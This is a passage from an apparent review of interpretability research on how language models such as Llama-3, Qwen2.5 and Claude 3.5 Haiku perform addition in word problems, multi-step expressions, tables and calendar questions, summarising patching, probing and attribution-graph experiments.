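| Full problem | The story | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculation | 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Expression with numbers | The story | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Expression with letters | The story with x and y | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

The gains are averages on GSM8K over four of the models, which have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Without chain of thought, all the models were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Chain of thought helped mainly with the calculation. The two largest models gained only about one point at writing expressions with letters.

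From this, Cheng and colleagues argue that poor final answers often reflect weak arithmetic rather than weak reasoning. That holds for GSM8K, where a model that can't write anything down has to do two to eight steps in a single pass. But on SVAMP, where each problem takes one operation, even the small models calculated well, often better than they wrote expressions. Most of the research on shared addition mechanisms uses one-operation problems, and there the harder part seems to be working out which calculation to do.

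The figures for GSM8K may also understate how much chain of thought helps with choosing operations. Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points on the full problems, so it must have solved at least 64.8% of them with chain of thought. Yet it wrote the correct expression with letters for only 56.7%, also with chain of thought. This is possibly because a model that works step by step can choose one operation, calculate, and then choose the next, without ever writing the complete formula, which is a different and perhaps harder task. Cheng and colleagues point to another possibility, that the models had seen some of the original problems in training.

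Arithmetic is not the only weakness. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote the correct algebraic expression for only 76.8% of the GSM8K problems without chain of thought and 78.1% with it.

### From story to sum, layer by layer

A model that can write "5 + 3" on request may not form that expression when it only has to give the answer. To find out whether models do, Cheng and colleagues looked inside Llama-3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They used a language model to write 1,200 templates for short problems and filled them with numbers up to 50. The templates came in pairs, and the two templates in each pair called for different operations. In one pair, someone who has some apples gets more in one template and gives some away in the other.

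They examined the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At each layer, they converted the activations into logits and checked whether the two numbers, the answer or words such as "add" stood out. They also patched activations between pairs of stories that differed only in the operation or only in the numbers.

Both methods gave the same sequence in Llama-3 8B. Attention moves the operation to the last position at layers 13 and 14, then moves the numbers there at layers 15 and 16. The MLPs begin the calculation at layer 18. Cheng and colleagues call this *abstract-then-compute*.

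If the operation really arrives before the numbers, it should be possible to move one without the other. Cheng and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a story that requires 5 + 3 into a story that requires 11 - 7. They replaced the output of one layer at the last position and let the later layers run as usual:

| Layer copied | What the activation should contain | Answer that should become more likely |
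|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | Addition, but no numbers yet | 11 + 7 = 18 |
| 15 or 16 | Addition, and 5 and 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 18 | Everything needed for the answer | 5 + 3 = 8, almost certainly |

The most interesting prediction is 18, because it is wrong for both stories and the model can only reach it by combining the operation from one with the numbers from the other. The probability of 18 began to rise when Cheng and colleagues copied layer 13. It peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15, when the copied activation began to bring in the 5 and the 3. The probability of 8 kept rising and was close to 1 from layer 18 onward. The probability of 4, the correct answer to the second story, dropped after layer 13. Other pairs of operations gave the same pattern.

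A second version of the experiment used letters instead of numbers in one story, so that its answer was "x - y". The other story required 5 + 3. If only subtraction transfers from the first story to the second, the second story's answer should change from 8 to 2. From layer 13 onwards, 2 became more likely and 8 less likely, and at around layer 15 the model's answer switched to 2. This worked about equally well whether the two stories were nearly identical or came from unrelated templates. Cheng and colleagues could also turn addition into multiplication or division this way.

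The story with letters also shows that the model represents the operation before having to write it. When the researchers copied the activation at the last position, the model was about to produce "x", the first part of the answer "x - y", but that activation already represented subtraction.

These results are good evidence that Llama-3 8B represents the operation separately from the numbers, at least in short stories. But they don't show how the model chooses the operation. Most of the addition examples that Cheng and colleagues print contain the word "more", and the subtraction examples paired with them don't. A model that just associates "more" with addition would also represent addition at layers 13 and 14, and that representation would transfer between stories just as well. Testing on unrelated templates doesn't rule this out, because they can share the same cue. Repeating the experiment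 on problems like Tom's apples would help, because "more" appears in them but the correct operation is subtraction.

The Qwen2.5 models went through the same sequence at later layers. The 7B model represented the operation at layers 18 to 20 and began the calculation at layer 22 or 23. The 14B model represented the operation at layers 29 to 32 and began the calculation at layer 36. Both models gave similar results on problems with two operations. Cheng and colleagues could not use Llama-3 8B for these problems because it got only 16.5% of them right. They note as limits that all the stories were in English, that the methods apply only to answers produced in a single step, and that the results identify layers rather than the attention heads or neurons responsible.

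### Where a distracting clause does its damage

Qu and Gomes found a similar order in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, on longer problems like those in GSM8K. They trained simple classifiers on the activation just before the final answer. Until about layer 22, a classifier could often identify the names and objects in the story, but its accuracy then fell from 78% to 53%, near chance. The numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy, and the answer was readable by the last layer, with 93%. They couldn't train a classifier for the full plan of operations because several equivalent formulas solve the same problem. They used patching to locate the plan instead, and concluded that the model determines the operations by layer 36.

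They used this sequence to find the stage at which an irrelevant clause misleads the model. They collected 346 pairs in which the model solved a problem with a neutral clause but failed with a distracting one. They then copied the activations for the entire question from the solved version into the failed one, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 22 or earlier fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 only 10% of the effect remained. The model must therefore have taken the wrong information from the question between those layers, where it also forms its plan of operations. If the clause had only confused it about which number goes where, copying should have continued to help until about layer 40.

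Qu and Gomes also identified 297 attention heads in these layers whose attention to the distracting clause made the model more or less likely to start using it. Without these heads, the model solved only 2% of the distraction-free problems it had solved before. Without 297 random heads from other layers, it still solved 98%. Annotators who did not know which heads were missing read a sample of the failed solutions. They found wrong or missing operations in 91% of the failures with the identified heads removed, compared with 10% for the random heads.

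Qu and Gomes also corrected 51% of the wrong answers by doubling the output of the 134 heads that worked against the distraction. Doing the same to random heads corrected 19%. But doubling the output of the heads that worked in favour of the distraction corrected 33%, so the heads do not divide neatly into helpful and harmful ones. The random heads came from both inside and outside the planning layers, so any large set of heads from those layers might have had similar effects. The evidence for where the damage happens is therefore better than the evidence for what these particular heads do.

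If this is right, a distracted model may still add and subtract correctly but evaluate the wrong expression, such as 5 + 3 - 2 for Mia's apples.

### A sparse route for bare sums

The numbers reach the last position at layers 15 and 16. To test how much of the other communication between tokens the model needs, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed as much of it as they could from Llama-3-8B. They developed the method on sums of three numbers from 0 to 100 and found that the model could work in three stages.

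For the first 15 layers, Mamidanna and colleagues made each token "wait" by replacing its activation with an average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but other numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the token 20 would still carry the information that it is 20 and part of a sum, but nothing about the 42. The "=" would carry the operation but none of the numbers. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to all the others, while each of the others attends only to itself and to a marker at the start of the prompt. After that, the last token can no longer attend to the numbers and has to finish the calculation with the information it already has.

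With these restrictions, Llama-3-8B still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved before. Mamidanna and colleagues call this measure faithfulness. It is a percentage of correct answers, unlike Nikankin and colleagues' score. On problems with two numbers, faithfulness was 85.4% for addition, 98.7% for subtraction, 71.0% for multiplication and 88.7% for division. Pythia and GPT-J also had routes of this kind, but they needed seven or eight layers to transfer the numbers and solved only 62% to 65% of the additions they had solved before.

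Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in the restricted model's two transfer layers, and it still got 95.5% of the three-number sums right. Three of the remaining five heads mainly attended to one number each. The same heads were important in the unrestricted model, which suggests that the sparse route is part of how Llama-3-8B normally adds, not a product of the restrictions.

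The three-number sums also show that the model can bring all three numbers to the last token and combine them there, without adding the first two at an earlier token.

Mamidanna and colleagues then tried the same route on two-number problems in other formats. The unrestricted model got at least 99% of these right. The table shows the share of its correct answers that survived the restrictions, with A and B standing for numbers:

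| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| The sum (or difference) of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum (or difference) of A and B? | 100% | 100% |
| If you add (or subtract) A to B, you will get | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| A short story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python code that assigns A and B to variables | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The route works when a sentence names the operation in words and applies it directly to the numbers, but it fails almost completely when the model has to connect the numbers with people or variables. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding stories and code requires additional components.

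Mamidanna and colleagues tested only one story for each operation, and the result doesn't show which restriction caused the failure. The method may also be partly responsible. On bare sums, they tried four other ways of making the tokens wait, and the model got nothing right with any of them, even though a working route existed. A near-zero score on stories therefore doesn't rule out a sparse route of their own.

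### Different routes to the same calculation

The calculation may have failed on stories because the experiment restricted how numbers move through Llama-3-8B, which could have kept them from reaching the calculation. The failure therefore doesn't establish that the model has separate addition mechanisms for bare sums and word problems.

The Python prompts, which assign values to *a* and *b* and then print *a + b*, show how this might happen. The unrestricted model may first copy the value of *a* from the assignment to the second *a*, and then from there to the last token. But during the waiting stage, the averaging erases the value from the second *a* because it varies across prompts. In the story, the model may similarly copy the number of cookies to the word "cookies" or to a person's name before copying it to the last token. Both explanations are guesses, but researchers could test them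 by lifting the restrictions one at a time.

In Exoo and colleagues' small network, numbers written in the sum and numbers looked up from variables took different routes and then entered the same MLP. The evidence from Llama-3-8B is compatible with a similar arrangement. In Cheng and colleagues' stories, the last position receives the operation by layer 14 and the numbers at layers 15 and 16. In the bare sums, the last position can work with the operation alone until layer 14 and must then receive the numbers at the same two layers. The routes may therefore differ mainly at the earlier tokens, before layer 15.

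The later layers also do similar work in both formats. In stories, Cheng and colleagues place the start of the calculation at layer 18. In bare sums, Mamidanna and colleagues found the correct answer among the three highest logits from around layer 24, while Nikankin and colleagues' classifier could read it from layer 16. These figures may be compatible, because a trained classifier can detect an answer before the model has converted it into a form that raises the answer's logit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, describe the same pattern in models that are good at arithmetic, where attention carries the inputs, MLPs combine them, and the correct result appears only in the final layers. They did not find this pattern in weaker models.

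Still, two calculations can use the same layers but different neurons, and researchers first compared neurons across formats in detail in 2026. Cheng and colleagues' method could provide another kind of evidence. They only copied activations between stories, but the same experiment would work with an equation. One could copy the layer 14 activation from "11 - 7 =" into the story in which Mia has 5 apples and picks 3 more. If the answer changed from 8 to 2, the mechanism that does the calculation in the story would have used an operation copied from an equation.

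## Problems that need several sums in a row, 2024 to 2026

Suppose Mia has 5 apples, picks 3 more and then gives 2 to Tom. A person would add 5 and 3, then subtract 2 from 8. Knowing how a language model adds explains the first step, but only if the model takes that step. The model might write "5 + 3 = 8" before going on, compute 8 internally and continue from there, or combine the three numbers without ever representing 8.

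### Chains of sums in a small network

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested whether a network can do several sums in a row without writing out the intermediate results. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", after which it had to give the value of c, 16, immediately. All arithmetic was modulo 23, and the training chains had up to five steps. The network solved every unseen chain of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven.

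To test whether the network computed each result in turn, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. They compared the chain with "a=4+1, d=a+10, c=1+d", where d is still 15, and with "a=4+1, d=a+4, c=1+d", where d is 9. If the network carries only the value of d forward, whether the 15 came from 10 + 5 or 5 + 10 should not matter after the second step. After that step, patching from the chain with the same d had little effect, while patching from the chain with a different d still had a strong effect. In another test, they restricted attention to the six tokens of the current step. The network failed completely, but recovered quickly once attention could reach the result of the previous step.

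This is good causal evidence of a chain of sums, but the training data made it unusually easy to learn. Each step came directly after the one it depended on, so the network never had to search for a variable. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the steps in the training data, accuracy fell sharply, and most of the errors involved subtracting a variable:

| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One subtracted | Two subtracted |
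|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 73% | 26% |
| 4 steps | 100% | 23% | 8% |
| 5 steps | 90% | 9% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. For "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", the network can compute 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 = 9 without working out a or b. If the second step is "b=10-a", the correct calculation is 10 - 6 - 2 + 4 = 6, where the 6 and the 2 must be subtracted although neither has a minus sign in front of it in the problem. The shortcut is a partial rule for the calculation, not a guess based on wording. Subtracting a variable isn't too hard in itself, since it barely affected the network trained on ordered steps.

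Large models had similar trouble. Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps can't be the main difficulty. However, they did not look inside these models, and a different mechanism that struggles with the same subtractions would produce the same errors. The test also covered only models from 2024.

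### When an intermediate result appears

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results inside the 48-layer model Qwen2.5-14B. They used expressions with three numbers, such as 3 + (6 - 2). To read an activation, they copied it from the "=" of this expression to the "=" of "0 + (0 - 0) =" and let the model continue. If the model then output 4, the activation represented the intermediate result, and if it output 7, the final one.

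Both kinds of result appeared only at the last token, from around layer 31. This agrees with what Mamidanna and colleagues found for sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and it means that Qwen doesn't work out the parenthesis at the parenthesis. What happened next depended on the expression. Li and colleagues sorted all 32 combinations of two operations and a position for the parentheses into three groups:

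| Intermediate result at the last token | Number of forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appears, then fades as the final result emerges | 9 | (a + b) + c, (a - b) + c, a + (b × c) |
| Becomes readable along with the final result | 16 | (a - b) - c, (a × b) × c, a × (b + c) |
| Hardly changes from layer to layer | 7 | (a + b) - c, a - (b + c), (a + b) × c |

Only the first group looks like a person's working, with each result used to compute the next. Mia's apples, (5 + 3) - 2, belong to the last group. The grouping has no obvious arithmetic logic. A model that added up signed numbers could skip the intermediate result in (a + b) + c as easily as in (a + b) - c, yet the intermediate result appears in only one of them. Perhaps the method detects some intermediate results better than others, although Li and colleagues got consistent results with a second method that converts activations directly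 into logits.

They also tried a story in which a share costs $523, falls by $54 and then doubles in price. The intermediate results followed similar trends, but the final results were harder to read and varied more between expressions.

An intermediate result could be readable without the model using it. To test for use, Li and colleagues took the expression (a - b) + (c - d), in which the two differences were most readable at the MLP of layer 33 and the final result from layer 36 onwards. They identified the attention heads that mattered most to each of these MLPs and replaced the outputs of the top 16 with outputs from a different expression. The table shows how often they could then read each result:

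| Heads replaced | a - b | c - d | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Those for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| Those for layer 36 | 50% | 44% | 26% |

Li and colleagues conclude that layer 36 relies on the differences from layer 33. The order is right, since disrupting the later heads damaged only the final result. But disrupting the earlier heads removed two thirds of the final results and only a small part of the differences. Those heads also bring the original numbers to the last token, so the final result may have failed because those numbers were missing. A more convincing test would change only the intermediate result, say from 4 to 5, and check whether the final result also rises by one.

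The important attention heads also differed by operation. Expressions with multiplication shared many heads with one another, as did expressions with division and expressions with addition and subtraction. An explanation of chained addition may therefore not apply to problems that also require multiplication.

### Ordinary addition, then one more

An artificial task gives a clearer case of two successive steps. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asked for 3+3. A model that follows the pattern should answer 7. All six models could do this to some degree, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

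Ye, Jia and Ren traced the extra 1 in Gemma 2 9B by swapping activations between runs with false sums and runs with true ones. Three groups of attention heads mattered. At each false answer in the examples, *previous-token heads* attend to the "=" just before it, where the model has presumably prepared the true answer. They think these heads detect the difference between the two answers. At the last "=", *function induction heads* attend to the earlier false answers and bring the "+1" to the new sum. Heads in the final two layers then appear to combine this with other information.

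Gemma needs the six function induction heads to give the off-by-one answer. With 16 false sums in the prompt, it gave that answer 86% of the time. When Ye, Jia and Ren replaced the output of these heads with their output from a run with true sums, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. Ordinary addition therefore still works without the second step, as we would expect if the model adds first and then adjusts the result.

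They also added the heads' output to a prompt that required no addition, "2=2, 3=", and the model's answer shifted from 3 towards 4. Nine heads together produce the "+1" effect, each contributing part of it. For example, one promotes the number after the input, another suppresses the number before it, a third promotes all larger digits and a fourth suppresses the input itself. The neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues combine partial rules in a similar way, but here the rules are in attention heads and apply to a number the model already has.

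Ye, Jia and Ren then replaced the same six heads' output in four other tasks:

- addition with answers that are off by two
- multiple-choice questions where the right answer is always the next letter
- a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later
- addition in base 8

Accuracy fell substantially in all four tasks, and the model mostly went back to the ordinary answer. It kept some accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other heads must contribute there. The result is evidence that the model reuses the same heads, since they shift a number in one task and a letter in another.

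Gemma's errors in base 8 show that a model can have two working mechanisms and still fail to combine them reliably. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, and 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. A model can get these answers by adding normally, then adjusting the result if the last digits sum to 8 or more. When no adjustment was needed, Gemma correctly left the ordinary sum alone 93% of the time. It was right only 16% of the time when both digits had to change, as in 13 + 35, and 14% when only the last digit did, as in 25 + 16. In these cases it mostly gave the ordinary sum. It had one mechanism for addition and another for shifting the result, but it had not reliably learned when to use the second.

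The task only partly resembles a word problem. Gemma inferred the second operation from examples, whereas in Mia's story a model has to infer it from the words "gives 2 to Tom". The second step was also always some kind of shift. Ye, Jia and Ren didn't study the MLPs that do the addition, and they acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully meet the usual tests of faithfulness and completeness.

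### Planning a written solution

In a single pass, a result that forms in a late layer is available only to the few layers after it. If the model writes that result down, the result enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. A model that writes out its steps then needs to do only one sum per line, which may be why chain of thought helps so much with calculation.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained the same kind of 12-layer GPT-2 that Lin and colleagues later used, also with arithmetic modulo 23, but had it write out its steps. Their problems resemble school word problems and describe how many backpacks each classroom has, how many classrooms each school has and so on, in shuffled order and with quantities that the question doesn't require. The solutions define one quantity at a time and split longer calculations into single operations.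 The network was trained on problems with up to 15 operations, or up to 21 in a harder version, and solved about 99% of new problems of the same kind. Accuracy stayed high on somewhat longer problems but fell to about 80% on the hardest.

Lin and colleagues' network, which had to answer immediately without writing out steps, had failed on shuffled statements. The two experiments differ in other ways, but writing out the steps probably explains most of the difference in results.

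The written solutions also suggest planning. Suppose a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and Y and leaves out E. The network almost always wrote the shortest solution to such problems, so it must work out whether the answer depends on a quantity like E before it writes the first line.

To see how much of the plan exists in advance, Ye and colleagues trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. There were six:

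| Property | Accuracy or typical use |
|---|---|
| Does the answer require this quantity? | 99.8% right before the first line, on 15-operation problems |
| Does this quantity depend on that one? | About 99%, even before the question |
| Has the solution already computed it? | Tracks progress after each line |
| What is its value? | Tracks progress after each line |
| Could the next line compute it? | About 99% |
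| Could the next line compute it, and does the answer require it? | About 99% overall, lower for the quantities that qualify on longer problems |

The second result is the most surprising. When the question came last, the network could already relate quantities that were irrelevant to the answer, even though its training solutions never included such quantities.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Here it is also unclear when the information was present. To ask about a quantity, Ye and colleagues added its name to the end of the text, trained a small adjustment to the input embeddings, and read the activation at the name. The network therefore processed the name with all its layers before the probe read anything, and could have worked out the dependency then instead of having it ready. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, which rules out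 that the probe solved the problem by itself, but not that the trained network worked out the dependency only after the name was added.

The network's mistakes provide a better link between the probes and its behaviour. Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in some problems, which made the network compute an unneeded quantity more often. Before the network wrote anything, the probe correctly classified about 90% to 98% of all quantities in these problems as needed or unneeded. Its accuracy fell to between 16% and 49% for the unneeded quantities that the network went on to compute, so the probe often predicted the extra step by classifying the quantity as needed.

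The link is weaker for wrong solutions. In most of them, the network computed a quantity before the values it depended on were available. The probe for whether a quantity could be computed next correctly classified it as not ready in 57% to 77% of these cases, compared with its usual accuracy of 99%. So in most of these mistakes, the network wrote the line even though its activations indicated that the quantity wasn't ready. Ye and colleagues did not intervene on any of this information. If they had changed the activations so that the probe classified E as necessary, and the network had then computed E, we would know that the network uses the plan the probe detects.

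A 20-layer network averaged 94.0% across the tests, compared with 68.6% for a 4-layer network about twice its size. Deeper layers were better at identifying necessary quantities that were many steps away from the question. This suggests that the network traces dependencies backwards through its layers. Even when the network writes its sums down, it still needs several internal steps to plan them.

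### Copying and checking

After "5 + 3 = 8", the model still has to copy the 8 into the next line, and an error in any line can spoil the answer. Suppose a solution has five lines, and for each line the model must choose the operation, copy the numbers and calculate. If each of these 15 actions succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, the whole solution succeeds with probability

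$$0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$$

An accurate account of the calculation would cover only five of the 15 actions.

Little work so far seems to trace arithmetic components through written reasoning. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, point out that researchers usually patch a single position, whereas written reasoning extends over many. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on SVAMP problems with two prompts, one that led it to write its steps and one that led it to answer directly. They then copied the output of attention heads at each word of the written solution into the direct run, just after "The answer is".

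Copying activations from a single head into the direct run had no meaningful effect. Copying them from a larger set of heads moved the run's answers towards those the model gave with written steps. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not have the same effect. Removing the heads made the model less accurate and less able to produce numbers.

This shows that attention heads carry useful information from the written steps, but not that the model uses its addition mechanism there. A head that reads from the end of "5 + 3 = 8" might carry the 8, which would help the direct run even if the head did no addition. The weaker effect of patching from other problems suggests that some of the information is more general, such as the form of the answer. Dura and colleagues patched attention heads, but the calculation seems to happen mostly in MLPs.

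We could test for copying more simply, without looking inside the model, by changing the written 8 to 9 and seeing whether the model continues with 9 - 2 = 7. If it still answers 6, it probably recomputed the sum or already had the answer. Dura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models often bypass their own written steps, so the model may not use the changed number.

Checking a solution is a separate skill from producing one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether short solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", were valid. The circuits the models used for this task relied heavily on *consistency heads*, which are attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the text with each other. Patching a few of these heads was enough to control the models'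 judgments.

An attention head that compares written numbers can detect a mismatch between 16 and 13, but not an error that the solution repeats, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." To catch that error, the model has to compare 16 with its own result for the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that this result forms mainly in later layers, so a middle-layer head cannot read it. When the researchers added activations from higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at finding errors. This suggests that the models could compute the right sum and still fail to use it for checking. The models were small, and they judged finished solutions, which may differ from correcting their own work while writing.

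### Following Mia's apples

For the story at the start of the section, the evidence depends on whether the model answers directly or writes "5 + 3 = 8" and "8 - 2 = 6":

| Link in the chain | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choose addition and subtraction | Causal, mainly for stories with one operation | Causal but coarse: removing many heads disrupts the choice |
| Put the operations in order | None for this story | Probes in a small network |
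| Compute 5 + 3 | No sign of an 8 in Qwen2.5-14B | Causal for the same equation on its own |
| Carry the 8 forward | Not applicable if there is no 8 | No test that isolates the number |
| Compute 6 | Causal for similar bare expressions | Causal for 8 - 2 on its own |
| Check the result | No separate check | Causal, but only for agreement between written numbers |

The evidence about the model's choice of operation comes from Cheng and colleagues' transfers between stories and Qu and Gomes's removal of attention heads. Neither method explains how the model gets from "gives 2 to Tom" to subtraction.

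A model that writes out its steps produces an equation, the format in which researchers have studied addition most closely. But they studied equations on their own, so applying their results here assumes that the model uses the same circuit when an equation follows a story. To test this, we could take the addition circuit found on standalone equations and ablate it only while the model completes "5 + 3 =". If the assumption holds, the 8 should become less likely, but the model should still be able to finish the solution if we restore the circuit and supply the 8.

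When a model answers directly, the order of events in a story may change how it solves the problem, even if the numbers and operations stay the same. If Mia gives away 2 apples before she picks 3, the answer is still 6, but the expression becomes (5 - 2) + 3. In expressions of this form, Li and colleagues did find an intermediate result that appeared and was then replaced by the final one.

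## Addition inside tables, dates and calendar questions, 2025 to 2026

The stories about Mia give the numbers and describe events that call for a sum. Language models also have to add when the text doesn't mention a sum, for example to predict the next entry in a column of rising costs or to name the month six months after August. If a model uses its ordinary addition mechanism for these tasks, that mechanism doesn't depend on the format of an equation.

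### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a *replacement model*, which approximately reproduces the output of the MLPs using 30 million units called *features*. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". An *attribution graph* shows how the features active on a given prompt affect one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only hypotheses about Claude. To test these, they changed the activity of features in Claude itself and measured how the output changed.

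For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

| Path | Early feature | Lookup feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add a number near 57 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add a number ending in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model combines an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5. Neither result is enough by itself, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, so the model needs no separate carrying step. GPT-2-XL combined rough size with remainders in a similar way.

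The *lookup features* in the middle work like entries in a memorised addition table for single digits. One might expect a simpler design, in which one feature reads both numbers and fires whenever the sum ends in 5. A unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this. Let $f$ be the contribution of the first number's last digit and $g$ that of the second, and suppose the unit fires when their total is positive. If it fires for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, then

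$$f(6) + g(9) + f(7) + g(8) > 0$$

The same four terms also make up the totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so at least one of those totals must be positive too, and the unit would fire for a sum that ends in 4 or 6. A network of such units needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for the answer contained the same kinds of features as before. Claude's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine a 6 with a 9, but the graph suggests that the tens digit comes from the sum's rough size, not a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data but learns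 to add by a different process. Asking a model therefore can't tell us whether it reuses its addition mechanism.

### One lookup feature in three kinds of text

When Lindsey and colleagues looked at ordinary text in which the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active, they found many passages that were not about arithmetic. In these passages, there was often a reason to expect a number ending in 5:

| Text | What comes next | Calculation |
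|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical measurements | The minute at which a measurement ends | Starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes: 45 |
| A business table | The next figure in a column of costs | $26,880 plus about $8,970: roughly $35,800 |
| A citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36 | The year of publication | 1959 + 36 = 1995 |

In the business table, the 6 and the 9 presumably come from 26 thousand and almost 9 thousand. If so, the feature can also work on rounded parts of larger numbers.

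The citation is the most surprising case because one of the two numbers being added, 1959, isn't in the text. It is the year before the journal was founded, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The attribution graph contains five features that also appear in plain sums. They combine with two groups of features, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for those founded in years ending in 0. The model thus seems to have both a rough founding date and its exact last digit, the two kinds of information it used for 36 + 59.

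An active feature might not influence the answer, so Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the lookup feature while Claude predicted the year. The prediction changed, mostly through the later features for the sum and the output. The researchers then replaced the lookup feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this should make the year end in 8, and Claude's prediction did change from 1995 to 1998. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this year, so the experiment is good evidence that the feature does the same computation in a citation as in a sum.

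This evidence covers only one lookup feature and one citation, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because the method worked on them. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't explain how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it identifies the numbers to add, and the experiments on word problems left the same questions open.

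In a last example, Claude correctly completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But other features detect that a multiplication follows, and when they are active, the 9 also feeds into the calculation of 27. Li and colleagues had found that the intermediate result in expressions of the form (a + b) × c hardly changed from layer to layer in Qwen2.5-14B. The two models may handle such expressions differently, or the methods may differ in what they detect.

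### Two ways to count months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested reuse on many more prompts, but in a narrower range of texts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. Lan and colleagues had suspected that Llama-2-7B answers such questions by turning months into numbers and adding, but could not isolate the addition.

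Earlier research had shown that language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles. A model could instead start at August on a circle of twelve months and rotate half a turn to February, without needing the number 14. The small networks in the modular addition experiments rotated numbers in much the same way.

Llama's accuracy already counts against simple rotation. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January, because the circle has no beginning or end. Feucht and colleagues tested every starting point with every amount up to two full cycles, and separated the questions whose answers pass the end of the cycle from the others:

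| Task | Number of questions | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

We would expect this if the model first computes an ordinary sum and then has to convert results that are too large. The evidence isn't conclusive, because questions that go past the end also tend to involve larger amounts, which could be harder for another reason.

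Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circles and found the circle of weekdays at the position of the weekday in the question, across many layers. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although their other experiments show that the model has combined the two inputs by layer 18.

### Swapping one quantity at a time

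Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find where the model combines its inputs. The last position may carry both the month and the number of months to add, and ordinary activation patching can't separate them. DAS searches for a small part of the residual stream that carries only one of them.

The method starts with a hypothesis about the quantities involved, here the starting month, the amount to add and the resulting month. The hypothesis predicts what should happen if one of them changes. For example, the original question might be "two months after April" and the second "six months after October". If we copy only the starting month from the second question into the first, the model should answer as if the question were "two months after October", so its answer should change from June to December. If we copy only the amount, the answer should be October, six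 months after April.

DAS then searches for directions in the residual stream that make these predictions come true. If $h_o$ is the activation for the original question and $h_c$ the activation for the second, the patched activation is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

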